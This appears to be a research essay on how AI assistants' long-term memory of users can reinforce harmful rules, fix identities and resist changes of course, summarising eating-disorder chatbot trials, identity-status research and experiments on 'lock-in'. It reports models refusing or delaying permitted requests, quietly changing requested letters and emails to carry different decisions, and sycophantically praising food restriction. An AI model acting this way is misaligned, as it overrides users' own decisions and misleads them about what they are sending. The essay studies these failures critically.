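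Some participants found the reminders valuable. One had listed stopping at the grocery store on the way home as a warning sign. When she told WellnessBot she was out walking after a binge, it reminded her not to go into the store, and she didn't. Another, whose rules were aimed at recovery, said she kept forgetting her resolutions not to binge or be obsessive, and that the nightly message helped "reinforce the rules I was trying to stick to".

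WellnessBot also gave harmful replies. It praised users for restricting what they ate, emphasized low-calorie food, and implied that a cookie was the one bad part of somebody's morning. It endorsed one woman's angry decision to avoid a family conflict that she had identified as the root of her disorder. In interviews afterwards, no participant reported that WellnessBot had harmed them. Many trusted it because they assumed its training data was reliable, and one thought it must be passing on the experience of people who had recovered.

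These replies are unlikely to have come from following a harmful rule, because Choi and colleagues had tried to remove such rules beforehand. Two of the researchers read every plan and asked participants to change or delete anything dangerous. One woman had wanted to live healthily by eating small portions of healthy food, without bingeing or purging, and she removed the part about small portions at their request. The bad replies that remained seem to have come more from harmful knowledge and a readiness to agree. In the family conflict, the researchers think WellnessBot often endorsed such statements because it had lost the context, so a better memory might have helped.

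The study therefore can't show what WellnessBot would have done with the original goals. Asking about small portions every night might have strengthened a rule that was part of the illness. Ten days would also have been too short to see whether a user was becoming more rigid, and the study had no comparison group.

Some of the profiles in Wang and colleagues' study resemble stored goals in that they give a target BMI as well as a current one. But the researchers varied the two figures together, so their results don't isolate the effect of the target. To measure fidelity, they would need to ask the same model the same question with and without a harmful rule in its memory. To learn how this affects people, they would have to follow users for months, and leaving a dangerous rule in place for that long would be hard to justify.

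### Chatbots that helped

Chatbots made for people with eating problems have done better in trials. In a randomized trial before Tessa's failure in 2023, a version with preprogrammed answers delivered an eight-session course based on cognitive behaviour therapy and reduced young women's concerns about their weight and shape. The contrast suggests that control over the answers matters more than whether a chatbot delivers them.

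Sharp tested ED ESSI, another chatbot with prewritten answers, in *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*. Sixty people waiting for eating-disorder treatment in Australia received a single 30-minute session with the chatbot or web information on the same topics. Over the next three months, eating-disorder symptoms, depression and anxiety fell more in the chatbot group, with small to moderate effects. When treatment became available, 93% of the chatbot group entered it, compared with 70% of the others. The trial was small, its participants knew which group they were in, and the researchers had developed the chatbot.

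A third chatbot, Topity, improved adolescents' body image in a randomized trial. The evidence is weaker for JEM, which teaches people about body image and eating disorders. In *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*, Sharp, Marini and colleagues surveyed 230 JEM users and found that they were generally satisfied. The survey was voluntary, had no control group, and didn't measure eating-disorder symptoms.

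Generative chatbots can help too. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Cheng, 2026) summarizes a trial by Heinz and colleagues of a generative chatbot for adults with depression, anxiety or a raised risk of eating disorders. Symptoms fell more among people given the chatbot than among those on a waiting list. A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, because people who receive nothing may also miss the benefit of attention and hope.

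These trials suggest that a chatbot doesn't have to make harmful rules worse. They don't show that a general assistant is safe, since its users bring it every kind of request and haven't come for treatment. By OpenAI's count, more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, according to *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026).

### Exercise and work

These studies covered exercise mainly as part of eating disorders. Choi and colleagues note that tracking meals or workouts is usually harmless or helpful, but can feed an obsession in someone with an eating disorder. Winecoff and Klyman write that dieting apps and activity trackers can leave vulnerable people feeling guilty and self-critical. If Ruth's assistant congratulated her on running thirteen kilometres to make up for a short run, it would be praising the part of her routine that was injuring her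 knee.

Winecoff and Klyman also worry that tools that praise productivity, endorse strict goals or point out small flaws could confirm a perfectionist's belief that her worth depends on what she achieves. This is an inference from what clinicians know about perfectionism. Pucci, Wang, Yim and their colleagues tested models on questions from or about people with eating disorders, so their results can't show how a model responds to someone who works compulsively.

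Overwork would also be harder to catch than a dangerous diet. If Ruth asks for help with a chapter at eleven at night, she is asking for nothing harmful, and helping her is reasonable. The problem is visible only if the assistant knows that she has worked every evening but one for six weeks and apologized for the one she took off. An assistant would need memory of earlier conversations to notice this, and even then, if it treated her writing schedule as a policy to protect, it might count the free evening as the problem.

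Winecoff and Klyman make a similar point about negative beliefs. Each exchange may look harmless while the effect builds up, so detecting the harm would require tracking how a person changes over time. To do this, companies would have to store more data about their users, which carries privacy risks.

### Safeguards for different causes

Safeguards against harmful knowledge can work on the content of an answer, but they have to cover the right topics. Winecoff and Klyman point out that MLCommons, an AI testing consortium, included eating disorders in its first safety benchmark but excluded dieting advice and negative body image. A model could pass that benchmark and still give someone with anorexia a conventional weight-loss plan.

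Companies can also train models to agree with users less. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic and led it to encourage harmful behaviour. A less agreeable model might question Ruth's plan to skip meals, but it could still remind her of her seven o'clock rule if it treated the rule as what she really wanted.

In the lava cake example from OpenAI's Model Spec, the model pauses to ask whether the user is making a deliberate exception. This is a sensible compromise for most people, but the question could imply to someone who feels worthless after eating dessert that she needs an excuse.

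The clinicians Pucci and colleagues consulted also suggested a pause for reflection, in which a model would ask "Are you sure you want to know this?" before giving information that might contribute to an eating disorder. This pause would make it harder to follow a harmful rule, whereas OpenAI's makes it harder to break a rule that the model assumes is good. To choose between them, a model needs to know how the rule is affecting the person.

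An assistant could try to find out whether a rule is harmful before storing it, as Choi and colleagues did with their participants' plans. When Ruth says she won't eat after seven, the assistant could ask what she expects to happen if she does. An answer about losing all control would be more worrying than one about heartburn. But Choi and colleagues had only 26 plans to read, knew that every writer had an eating disorder, and could discuss doubtful cases with each other. A general assistant would have to make the same judgement about millions of rules, many from people who sound as if they are just getting organized.

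## Whether remembered commitments can fix an identity too early

A rule that is harmless when someone makes it can limit her later if it becomes a description of who she is. Ruth made her rule about weekday invitations so that she could finish a book. If her assistant stores it as "Ruth is a solitary person", that description will remain after the book is finished and affect more than weekday invitations. It might also discourage her from finding out whether it is true. Psychologists use the term identity foreclosure for committing to an identity without first exploring alternatives.

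### Marcia's four statuses

In the 1960s, the psychologist James Marcia built on Erik Erikson's theory of how people form an identity. He proposed sorting people by whether they have explored different possibilities and whether they have committed to any. *Change Within Stability* (Larsson, Carlsson and colleagues, 2026) describes the four statuses that result.

| | Committed | Not committed |
|---|---|---|
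| Exploring, or has explored | Achievement | Moratorium |
| Has not explored, and isn't exploring | Foreclosure | Diffusion |

Four twenty-year-olds might approach work in different ways. One tried nursing and carpentry and settled on carpentry, which is called achievement. Another is still trying things out, which is called moratorium. A third will become a carpenter because her parents always expected it, and she has never seriously considered anything else, which is called foreclosure. The fourth has no plans and isn't looking for any, which is called diffusion.

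An assistant could store "wants to be a carpenter" about two of these people without knowing that only one of them had explored. A trained interviewer can usually tell them apart by asking how they reached their decision. When a second member of Larsson's team recoded a sample of interviews, the two coders agreed on a person's status 85% to 95% of the time.

Ruth has wanted to be a serious writer since she was young. If she took that ideal from her parents and never questioned it, her identity was foreclosed before she had an assistant. The assistant's memory could still help keep it that way.

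### How long people stay foreclosed

*Identity status change during adolescence and young adulthood* (2010), a meta-analysis of 124 studies, found that in the studies that followed people over time, an average of 49% kept the same identity status. Another 36% moved in a direction that the theory counts as progress, such as from foreclosure to achievement, and 15% moved the other way. In *On the progression and stability of adolescent identity formation*, Meeus, van de Schoot and colleagues (2010) surveyed 1,313 adolescents five times and found that 63% stayed in the same status throughout, but some who had committed themselves early later reached achievement.

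Larsson and colleagues interviewed the same 105 Swedes about work, relationships and parenthood at ages 25, 29, 33 and 39. About a third were foreclosed at each age, but these were often different people, and only 15 were foreclosed at all four interviews. Of the 34 foreclosed at 25, 12 had left that status by 29, and of the 41 foreclosed at 29, 17 had left it by 33. Leaving then became rarer, with 7 of 36 doing so between 33 and 39.

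These numbers are small, and the researchers could have missed changes between interviews. Still, foreclosure often seems to end, especially before people reach their mid-thirties. If an assistant can prolong it, this would probably matter most for young users, many of whom would otherwise have moved out of it.

A person's status can also stay the same while her commitments change. A few of the Swedes had replaced their commitments entirely but had explored about as much as before. Others moved from achievement to foreclosure, which is odd because nobody can undo having explored. So the interviewers must have been responding partly to how people described their pasts, and an assistant that reminds people of their past could influence how they describe it.

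### How the foreclosed fare

In Marcia's model, achievement is the ideal outcome, but foreclosed people often do well. Larsson and colleagues note that earlier studies generally linked foreclosure with high wellbeing. In *Identity Statuses and Psychosocial Adjustment in Chinese Adolescents*, the foreclosed group had the lowest anxiety, the highest wellbeing and the greatest resilience of the five groups. Some psychologists conclude that having commitments matters more than how a person formed them.

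In a 2021 review, *Dynamics of Identity Development in Adolescence*, Branje, de Moor and colleagues found that adolescents with strong, stable commitments tended to be better adjusted, while those who remained uncertain about who they were tended to be more anxious, lonely and depressed. The evidence is inconsistent on whether commitments make teenagers happier or happier teenagers find it easier to commit.

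These findings make it hard to argue that foreclosure is harmful in itself. The carpenter who never considered another trade may enjoy her work for forty years. If commitment does improve wellbeing, an assistant that helps people keep their commitments could benefit them.

But a wellbeing questionnaire can't measure what someone would have gained from a life they never considered. Unexamined commitments may also be weaker. In *Daily Identity Dynamics in Adolescence Shaping Identity in Emerging Adulthood*, young adults with closed identities were less strongly committed than those with achieved identities, and thought about their commitments less.

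Periods of doubt can also be useful. Branje and colleagues describe a five-year study of Dutch adolescents who, after a year of reconsidering their relationships more than usual, reported stronger commitments to them the next year. The researchers didn't find the same pattern for education, so doubt may not always help. Still, if an assistant responds to a teenager's doubts about her friends by reminding her how much she used to like them, it might end that doubt too soon.

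### Why someone might accept an unflattering description

An assistant's description can shape how Ruth sees herself only if she accepts it to some extent. Few people would object to a flattering description. William Swann's self-verification theory explains why people might also accept an unflattering one. It holds that people seek and prefer feedback that confirms how they already see themselves.

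In one experiment that Swann (1997) recounts, people chose between meeting someone who had formed a favourable impression of them and someone who had formed an unfavourable one. People with positive self-views preferred the favourable evaluator, while people with negative self-views preferred the unfavourable one. Researchers in different laboratories have replicated the result more than a dozen times. UT Austin's *Work of psychologist featured in Washington Post* (2007) describes a similar finding that married people with low self-esteem felt closer to spouses who rated them negatively.

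As Gregg (2009), a critic of the theory, summarizes it, people need a coherent sense of themselves to predict and control their lives, so they look for confirmation that they are who they think they are. The main rival, self-enhancement theory, holds that people want to think well of themselves. Swann, Griffin and colleagues point out that it predicts people with low self-esteem will prefer praise.

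Swann and colleagues compared these explanations by recording what people said as they chose whom to meet. The remarks of people with negative self-views fitted self-verification better, while people with positive self-views seemed to want both confirmation and praise.

A simpler explanation is that people prefer evaluators who seem to be right. If Ruth is sure she is bad company, she will think a stranger who finds her delightful has misjudged her. She needn't be trying to protect her identity. Under either explanation, if she found "doesn't enjoy people" in her assistant's memory, she might leave it there because it looked accurate.

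The experiments are about whom people want to meet or feel close to. They don't show that hearing the same description for months makes a person believe it more strongly, or that people respond to an assistant's opinion as they would to a spouse's.

### From a remark to a description

Suppose Ruth mentions in January that she is better on her own. Her assistant stores the remark and begins to suggest solitary evenings, telling her that she prefers her own company. She agrees and goes out less. The assistant has no reason to ask whether she might like a choir, and she has fewer chances to find out for herself. By June she hardly ever goes out, which seems to confirm the description, although this is partly because of the assistant's suggestions. This can happen without relational schema lock-in, because the assistant never overrides a request and Ruth stops making requests that don't fit the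 description.

Interviews with users of AI companions show that something like the early steps can happen. For *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 people, eight of them specifically about memory. One, who talked daily to a companion on the app Xingye, said it treated them as "introverted" across situations, although they were sometimes outgoing. Another complained that their companion still treated them as guarded even when they spoke openly. A third didn't want their companion to remember a passing mood for more than a week.

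These users noticed the mistakes and objected. The person labeled "introverted" said that correcting the companion could help. Someone who agreed with the label would have had no reason to mention it. Eight interviews also can't show how often companions do this.

One test in *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI systems' answers still relied on a user's temporary interest, such as planning a cruise, after it had ended. The researchers, from Meta, the University of Pennsylvania and MIT, built 200 simulated users from more than a million anonymized social media interactions. GPT-5.5 relied on the old interest in 26% of cases when it kept a written summary of the user, and in 51% when it looked up separate stored facts. Coding agents that searched the user's full history did so in 37% to 40% of cases.

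Jiang and colleagues also tested whether systems could leave out personal information when it was irrelevant, sensitive or unwelcome. When the models were given a written summary instead of the full history, GPT-5.5's score fell from about 75% to 71%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's rose from 57% to about 70%. When the researchers swapped the summaries, GPT-5.5 did worse and Gemini did better. Performance therefore depends on how a model uses its memory as well as on what the memory contains.

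A system could do well on some of these tests and still narrow what a person considers. Jiang and colleagues mark a social media feed down if it keeps returning to the same topic, but the new topics must still fit what the system knows about the user. If Ruth's feed moved from solitary walks to solitary pottery, it could pass. They also penalize phrases such as "I know you like X" and reward answers that serve an inferred motive without naming it. This avoids embarrassing people, but Ruth can't dispute the motive the system has inferred if it never tells her.

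Hearing a description repeatedly might itself influence how a person sees themselves. Branje and colleagues report a study of adolescents discussing identity with their peers, in which finding and repeating a keyword helped them explore an aspect of themselves and reach tentative commitments. An assistant that keeps repeating "solitary" might have a similar effect, though the word would come from its stored notes rather than the conversation.

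The claim that an assistant's memory causes identity foreclosure is still a hypothesis. Guo and colleagues didn't measure how their participants' identities changed, and Jiang and colleagues tested systems on simulated users. To test the claim, researchers could randomly assign young people an assistant with or without long-term memory and interview both groups over several years. They would need to measure exploration separately from commitment, because stronger commitment might be a benefit.

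### Stable and revisable records

Some designers want an agent's model of its user to stay stable. In *Avatar Intelligence*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose agents that act for a person across many tasks, based on an "identity-continuous" model of the person's values, trade-offs and ways of reasoning. In one example, a work trip conflicts with a parent–teacher meeting that the user promised weeks earlier to attend. The agent looks for a later departure before it considers missing the meeting. A parent who delegates her calendar would want the agent to remember that promise.

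The same consistency could spread a mistake. In this design, separate versions of the agent for work and social life share one model of the user. If the model labelled Ruth as solitary because of how she writes, the version that handled her social life would use that label too, much as the companion on Xingye applied "introverted" everywhere. Wu and colleagues want the model to be updateable and would let users revise their goals or withdraw the agent's authority at any time. But Ruth can more easily revise a goal she has set than a habit of reasoning the agent has inferred, unless the agent shows her the inference.

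Other designers focus more on letting people read and correct what a system has stored. Jiang and colleagues see this as an advantage of written summaries, and several of Guo and colleagues' participants asked for it. Guo and colleagues also wrote instructions telling a model to check a memory before using it, for instance by asking whether it is still current and whether it supports the conclusion. They note that one bad night doesn't define a personality. In a test on 80 invented situations, two AI judges preferred answers written with these instructions, by 15 and 23 percentage points overall. The advantage was unclear for the GPT and Claude models, and no human users rated the answers.

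An editing screen is less useful to someone who agrees with a limiting description. A foreclosed person may read "wants to be a carpenter" and find nothing to correct, and Swann's experiments suggest that someone with low self-esteem may leave an unkind entry unchanged. The text can also change after Ruth has approved it. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, models dropped or reworded about 14% of the lines in their summaries at each update. It would help to keep Ruth's own words, with their date and purpose, because "In January, no weekday invitations until the book is finished" is easier to outgrow than "solitary".

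Deleting old entries may sometimes be better than correcting them. In *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, Dorri and Zwick (2025) argue that people can forgive each other and change partly because both sides forget. They imagine a financial assistant that reminds a user she regretted her impulsive purchases last January and suggests revisiting her budgeting rule. The reminder may be useful, but it also makes the assistant the authority on their shared past. Dorri and Zwick propose that visible records and deletion tools would reduce the harm, though they haven't tested this.

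People don't always forget as readily as this argument requires. A family may keep calling someone "the shy one" for thirty years. But a person can escape her family's opinion by spending time with people who don't share it, whereas an assistant she uses for work, friends and health may apply one view of her to all three.

### Being remembered through a change

Being remembered can also help people change. Guo and colleagues' participants often took being remembered as a sign of care, and one liked it when a companion asked whether the jasmine from their last conversation had dried. Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, gave 19 people an emotional support companion for 14 days. Participants found its guided conversations more helpful over time. The support felt more personal when the companion remembered their experiences, but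 it had more trouble adapting to changes in their lives when it forgot corrections and repeated advice. Two weeks is too short to see an identity change, and the ratings may have risen partly because people learned how to use the companion.

Memory is especially useful to someone who knows what she wants to change about herself. In one of Guo and colleagues' invented examples, a user has previously mentioned three habits she wants to change: taking on too much at work, struggling to refuse requests, and staying up late procrastinating. She now says she feels she is going back to how she used to be, and asks for help working out which situation she means. An assistant that had forgotten the earlier conversations would not know about any of these habits.

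An assistant can also remember that someone wants to change. If Ruth says she would like to become a person who sings, the assistant can weigh that wish against the description "solitary" the next time it suggests something for a Wednesday. If she joins the choir and then, in October, thinks of quitting, the assistant could remind her that she was nervous before her first rehearsal and came home happy.

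Markus, a participant in Larsson and colleagues' study, changed how he explained his career without leaving his industry. At 33 he attributed it to coincidence. By 39 he had started his own company and still thought his career was largely a coincidence, but he added that the work suited him because he liked numbers and was good at reading maps and picturing spaces. An assistant that had kept his earlier account could help him see how his view had changed, if it presented the account as something he said at 33. If it presented coincidence as the whole explanation, it would leave out what he had since learned about himself.

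## What assistants do when a user changes course

Someone who has changed will eventually ask her assistant for something that doesn't fit its notes about her. When Ruth asks for a message accepting the choir's invitation, an assistant that remembers January can err in opposite ways. It can give too much weight to what she says now, which is sycophancy, or to what it has already concluded about her, which is relational schema lock-in. Yang calls lock-in a "temporal counterpoint" to sycophancy because the assistant still defers to the user, but to an inferred earlier version of her.

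Yang uses "relational schema" to mean an assistant's interpretation of the facts it remembers about a person, taken together. An assistant might remember that Ruth is writing a book, that she turned down two dinners, and that she apologized for taking an evening off. Its schema might include an expectation that she will regret going out. Lock-in begins only when the assistant uses this view, without her permission, to refuse, delay or alter what she asked for. It could hold the same view and still write her message, mentioning its doubts only if she asked.

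Memory can also make an assistant more likely to agree with the user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain and Park (2025) tested how two weeks of context from 38 people affected models' answers. Models tended to agree more when they had context, and a stored profile of the user had the largest effect, raising agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same profile might therefore lead an assistant to flatter Ruth while she follows her rules and resist her when she stops following them.

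### Complaints, and one satisfied programmer

Yang searched Reddit, Hacker News, app reviews and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu for accounts of AI systems opposing what a user wanted, and kept 118. In one, a user asked for another image and called it the final attempt. The assistant listed the pictures the user had already tried that day, pointed out that there had been several "final" attempts, said the user was procrastinating, and refused. Another assistant declined a technical request and cited the user's unrelated remark about poor sleep. On some role-playing apps, users wrote that their character was leaving, and the system wrote that the character stayed.

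People are more likely to post about an assistant that annoyed them than about one that did what they asked, so the reports don't show how common such behaviour is. The cause is sometimes unclear too. An engineering student got no help choosing electrical parts while logged in, but got detailed help after logging out. The student's history may have made the difference, but a chatbot can also give different answers to the same question.

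One report describes a similar refusal. A programmer who wanted to learn a project's architecture told an assistant at the start not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete class (a self-contained unit of a program), the assistant declined because of the earlier instruction, and the programmer celebrated. Yang doesn't count this as lock-in, because the programmer had authorized the assistant to keep to a lasting rule.

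This case is close to what a policy-tracking assistant is for, since it involves a personal rule about how to learn. But the authorization is less clear than Yang suggests. The programmer told the assistant not to write complete code but didn't say what it should do if they later asked for some, and someone with a deadline that evening might have been furious. The programmer's reaction removed the doubt, but only after the assistant had to decide.

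### The executive's letter

Yang tested whether a user's history causes resistance by staging the same conflict repeatedly with six models. A program played an executive who had removed a senior technical employee, Alex, four months earlier. The executive and the model discussed the decision for ten rounds. The model wrote its own side, so it helped form the view the executive later abandoned.

In one version, the executive remained sure that removing Alex was right. In another, the executive had doubts but kept returning to that view. In both, the executive ended by asking for an email offering Alex the job back. In a third, the executive came to see the removal as a mistake, but then asked for an announcement that the company would look for someone else. The executive never explained the change of mind. Yang ran each version 15 times with each model.

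| Model | Delivered the text | Questioned or delayed | Refused outright | Delivered texts with unrequested changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 45 | 38 | 3 | 3 of 4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 of 45 | 2 | 17 | 9 of 26 |
| GLM-5 | 34 of 45 | 8 | 3 | 13 of 34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 of 45 | 1 | 0 | 29 of 44 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 44 of 45 | 0 | 1 | 8 of 44 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45 of 45 | 0 | 0 | 9 of 45 |

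Yang also sent the requests as the first message of a new conversation, and the five models tested wrote all 130 texts. Gemini, which had resisted only once, was left out because Yang no longer had access to it. The five models therefore had no general objection to rehiring or replacing Alex, and resisted only when the request contradicted an earlier conversation.

The models seem to have resisted for different reasons. Claude resisted whichever way the executive changed course, so it appears to have defended whatever conclusion the conversation had reached. Kimi and GLM mostly resisted bringing Alex back. They usually wrote the announcement ruling out Alex's return, so their resistance probably came partly from their own opinion of the decision.

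Of the 49 replies that questioned or delayed, 44 cited something the executive had said or committed to, while only 11 generalized about the executive's habits or tendencies. The models mostly held the executive to earlier statements, and a policy-tracking assistant stores the same kind of statements.

Earlier doubts made one model, Kimi, more resistant. It delivered the email in 8 of 15 runs when the executive had been sure about removing Alex, but in only 4 of 15 when the executive had wavered. An assistant that behaved this way would be hardest on people who had been changing their minds gradually. If Ruth had spent the spring wondering aloud whether she missed company, the assistant might treat her acceptance in June as further indecision.

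Some resistance was reasonable. A colleague who had spent an hour agreeing that Alex had to go would probably ask what had changed before drafting the offer. Yang notes that the test doesn't show how models respond when users explain themselves. But the models could have asked and still written the email. Yang counted a text as delivered even if the model objected before or after it, so voicing a concern wouldn't have made a model fail.

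Assistants also made changes that nobody had requested in 71 of the 197 texts they delivered. DeepSeek nearly always delivered the text, but it often added apologies, self-blame or conciliatory phrases. Some of this is ordinary drafting, since an email offering someone a job back may need some warmth. It is more serious if the executive signs an admission of fault they hadn't decided to make.

After each request, the executive asked whether there was anything else to hear before acting. In 268 of 270 replies, the model gave an opinion based on the earlier conversation. GPT-5.5 delivered all 45 texts and then gave such an opinion in all 45 runs. An assistant can therefore remember a user's earlier view, and even disagree with the change, without obstructing it.

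### A company that was to stay private

GPT did worse in Yang's second scenario. A founder spent ten turns working through concerns about listing a company on the stock market, concluded that it should stay private, and asked for an email telling the board. GPT-5.4, which stood in for GPT-5.5, never wrote that email in 15 runs. It withheld the email in two runs and wrote one announcing a pause or a delay in the other 13.

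Across the six models, only 9 of 90 replies carried out the founder's decision, and seven of those came from GLM. Another 45 withheld the email, including all 15 of Claude's, and 36 changed the decision. Yang calls this last response artifact substitution, because the user receives the kind of document she asked for but with a different decision in it.

The founder reached the decision during the conversation, so the models may have treated it as tentative. They may also have used "pause" as a diplomatic way to say "stay private". The difference would be large for the board, which would keep preparing to list a company whose founder had decided to keep it private. Yang's check without any history covered only the texts about Alex, so it is less certain that the earlier conversation caused the changes here.

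### What people sent

Yang then studied how such replies affect people. In July 2026, 360 adults in the United States each played an investor who had put $10,000 into a startup. Each chose reasons for supporting it and worked with an AI assistant on a letter urging other investors to join. The lead investor then withdrew $6,000, and all the participants chose to pull out too. Each signed a statement explaining why and told the assistant to prepare a letter cancelling their investment.

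The assistant's replies followed a script. Yang randomly assigned each participant to one of six versions and afterwards asked whether they wanted to cancel the investment or only suspend it.

| What the assistant did | Sent a cancellation | Sent a suspension | Favoured suspension afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 88.3% | 0% | 43.3% |
| Questioned the decision, citing the participant's main reason for investing | 46.8% | 0% | 64.5% |
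| Questioned the decision without citing the earlier exchange | 55.0% | 0% | 56.7% |
| Asked whether the participant wanted its view first | 60.7% | 0% | 57.4% |
| Openly opposed the decision, citing the earlier exchange | 59.6% | 0% | 59.6% |
| Wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing this out | 11.7% | 75.0% | 70.0% |

In the last group, 45 of 60 people sent the AI's suspension letter after asking for a cancellation. They could read the whole letter and ask for changes before sending it. Yet on average they rated the assistant as no more inclined to question their decision than did people whose assistant had complied.

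Eleven of the 45 said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel, although they had sent a letter that did something else. The other 34 now favoured suspension. Yang asked only after the letters had been sent, so these 34 may have changed their minds when they read the letter, or gone along with what they had already done.

When the assistant resisted openly, by contrast, fewer people sent a letter, but everyone who did sent the one they had asked for. Quoting a participant's own reason for investing had no detectable effect beyond that of questioning the decision. This is some evidence against the idea that an objection has more influence when it comes from an assistant that remembers the user.

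Even when the assistant only asked permission to comment, this reduced the number of people who sent a letter. Some of the drop may come from the extra step. In all four of these versions, the assistant's first reply contained no letter, so participants had to repeat the instruction or say they wanted to go ahead.

The group whose assistant complied complicates the comparison. Of its 60 members, 53 sent the cancellation, but 26 said afterwards that they favoured suspension. So at least 19 people cancelled and then said they preferred suspension, perhaps because the money was imaginary and they didn't feel strongly either way. A ready-made letter makes it easy to act on a decision before it is firm, whatever decision it contains. The compliant assistant at least acted on the decision the participant had announced.

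### From business letters to personal rules

All these experiments are about business decisions, not personal policies. Rehiring Alex is a single decision that affects someone else's livelihood, so a colleague would have good grounds to question it. How Ruth spends her Wednesdays is her own affair, so models might resist her less. Or they might resist her more, because people often adopt a policy to get past moments when they want to break it, and a request to break it can look like the lapse it was meant to prevent.

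The history also differs, because Yang's models had just spent ten rounds helping to build the view that the user dropped, whereas Ruth's assistant might retrieve one line stored five months earlier. Yang considers it plausible that lock-in also occurs with memory that lasts between conversations, but didn't test this. A closer test would be to store a rule like Ruth's in a model's memory, start a new conversation, and ask for the acceptance with and without giving a reason.

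### When a remembered preference should count

Researchers have also tested stored preferences in more everyday settings, though mostly with milder preferences than Ruth's rules. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (January 2026), Feng, Gan and colleagues tested whether models can identify when a remembered preference should affect an answer. They used three labels for how much a preference should matter. A model should ignore a user's liking for blue when it recommends books. A liking for spicy food can support a restaurant suggestion, but other suggestions are fine too. A user's vegetarianism should dominate the choice of restaurant.

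The four models had explicit instructions to judge whether each preference applied. They correctly identified between 6% and 38% of the preferences they should ignore, while people identified 86%. GPT-5 identified 12% of these, but 82% of the preferences that should dominate. When a request came with several preferences, people classified the whole set correctly 73% of the time, and no model did so more than 6% of the time.

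These results slightly overstate how well people do, because the researchers removed questions on which a human annotator kept disagreeing with the official label. They conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences, but the smallest model they tested, Qwen2.5-7B, was the worst.

The three labels suit Ruth's rule on invitations better than a choice between following it and dropping it. The rule might dominate when a colleague proposes drinks, only support a suggestion when the choir is involved, and have no bearing on a medical appointment. Feng and colleagues' remedy has the model consider how the user would have worded her request if she had wanted the preference to count. This fixed about 80% of the failures they collected from a commercial assistant.

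Newer models still have trouble with this. Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *PairPref*, gave eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, the same preference and the same request in two situations. In one example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. The user has enough credit for it in the first situation, but only enough for coffee from a self-serve urn in the second. When Claude could choose from four prepared replies, it picked a suitable one each time. When it wrote its own reply to the second situation, it told the user to skip the urn and have coffee at another shop later.

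In 71% to 92% of the pairs, the models' written answers relied on the preference in both situations, although it suited only one. Both answers were appropriate in 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs. With a stricter prompt, which explained that a preference can be true without applying, GPT-6 Astra relied on the preference in both situations in 54% of pairs, down from 71%. Another AI model graded the answers, and the researchers left out those that offered two options without choosing between them. But if Ruth asks for ideas for Wednesday, the best answer might offer her both a choir and a quiet evening.

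In Lu and colleagues' test, the user's preference stays the same. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests preferences that change. Its simulated users mention a life event, such as becoming a chief executive, without saying what they now want. All 25 models in the main test chose the outdated preference more often than if their mistakes had been spread evenly. The excess was small, at 29% of wrong answers against an expected 25%. In a further test, adding one sentence that stated the change raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy by 22 percentage points and that of a Gemini 4 model by 11.

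Ruth can therefore help her assistant by telling it that a rule has lapsed, since it may otherwise keep applying the rule. But telling it may not be enough. Yang's executive stated the new decision plainly, and some models still didn't act on it.

An assistant shouldn't assume that every event changes a person's preferences, either. Li and colleagues also followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate six preferences that an upcoming event might affect. After 17.5% of 470 events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale, and some of this movement may be ordinary fluctuation. If Ruth's assistant dropped her rules whenever she mentioned some news, it would often drop rules she still wanted.

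### A model of falling behind

These experiments cover one request at a time. An assistant's influence could also build up over thousands of conversations in which it never refuses anything. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this. In the model, a person gradually adapts to her changing surroundings, while her assistant pulls her back towards its record of what she used to value.

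The simplest version has one user and three changing quantities. E stands for the values that would best suit her surroundings, V for the values she holds, and M for the assistant's record of her values. Two equations describe how fast V and M change:

dV/dt = w(E − V) + α(M − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

Here w is how quickly she adapts to her surroundings, α is how strongly the assistant pulls her towards its record, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates that record. Each term moves one quantity towards another, faster when they are further apart.

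Suppose that E changes at a constant speed, v. After a while, V and M change at that speed too, each staying a fixed distance behind, so both rates of change equal v. The second equation becomes v = λ(V − M), which means that the record trails the user by v/λ. Since M − V is therefore −v/λ, the first equation becomes

v = w(E − V) − αv/λ.

Solving this for the distance between the user and her surroundings gives

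E − V = v(1 + α/λ)/w = [(α + λ)/(λw)] × v.

In their simulations, Tomašev and colleagues normally set α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05. The lag is then 0.2/0.005 = 40 times the speed of change, so the user holds the values that suited her surroundings 40 time steps ago. Without any pull from the assistant (α = 0), the lag is still 20 times the speed of change, because she needs time to adapt. With α back at 0.1 and λ raised to 0.5, so that the assistant updates its record faster, the lag is 0.6/0.025 = 24 times the speed of change. The faster updating cuts the delay caused by the assistant from 20 time steps to 4.

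The distance between the user and the record, v/λ, doesn't depend on α. A stronger pull leaves her further behind her surroundings, but the record still matches her just as closely. Tomašev and colleagues assume that people use an assistant less when its picture of them is wrong, so in their model she has no reason to use it less. They call this a trust trap. Sycophancy makes it worse by hiding how outdated the record is, so an assistant could flatter someone while holding her back.

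They also simulated sudden changes in the surroundings and found that people took longer to recover when the pull was stronger. They describe a strongly influenced population as trapped after an extreme shock, but they prove that the effects of a single shock eventually fade in their basic model, so the population there recovers slowly rather than staying trapped.

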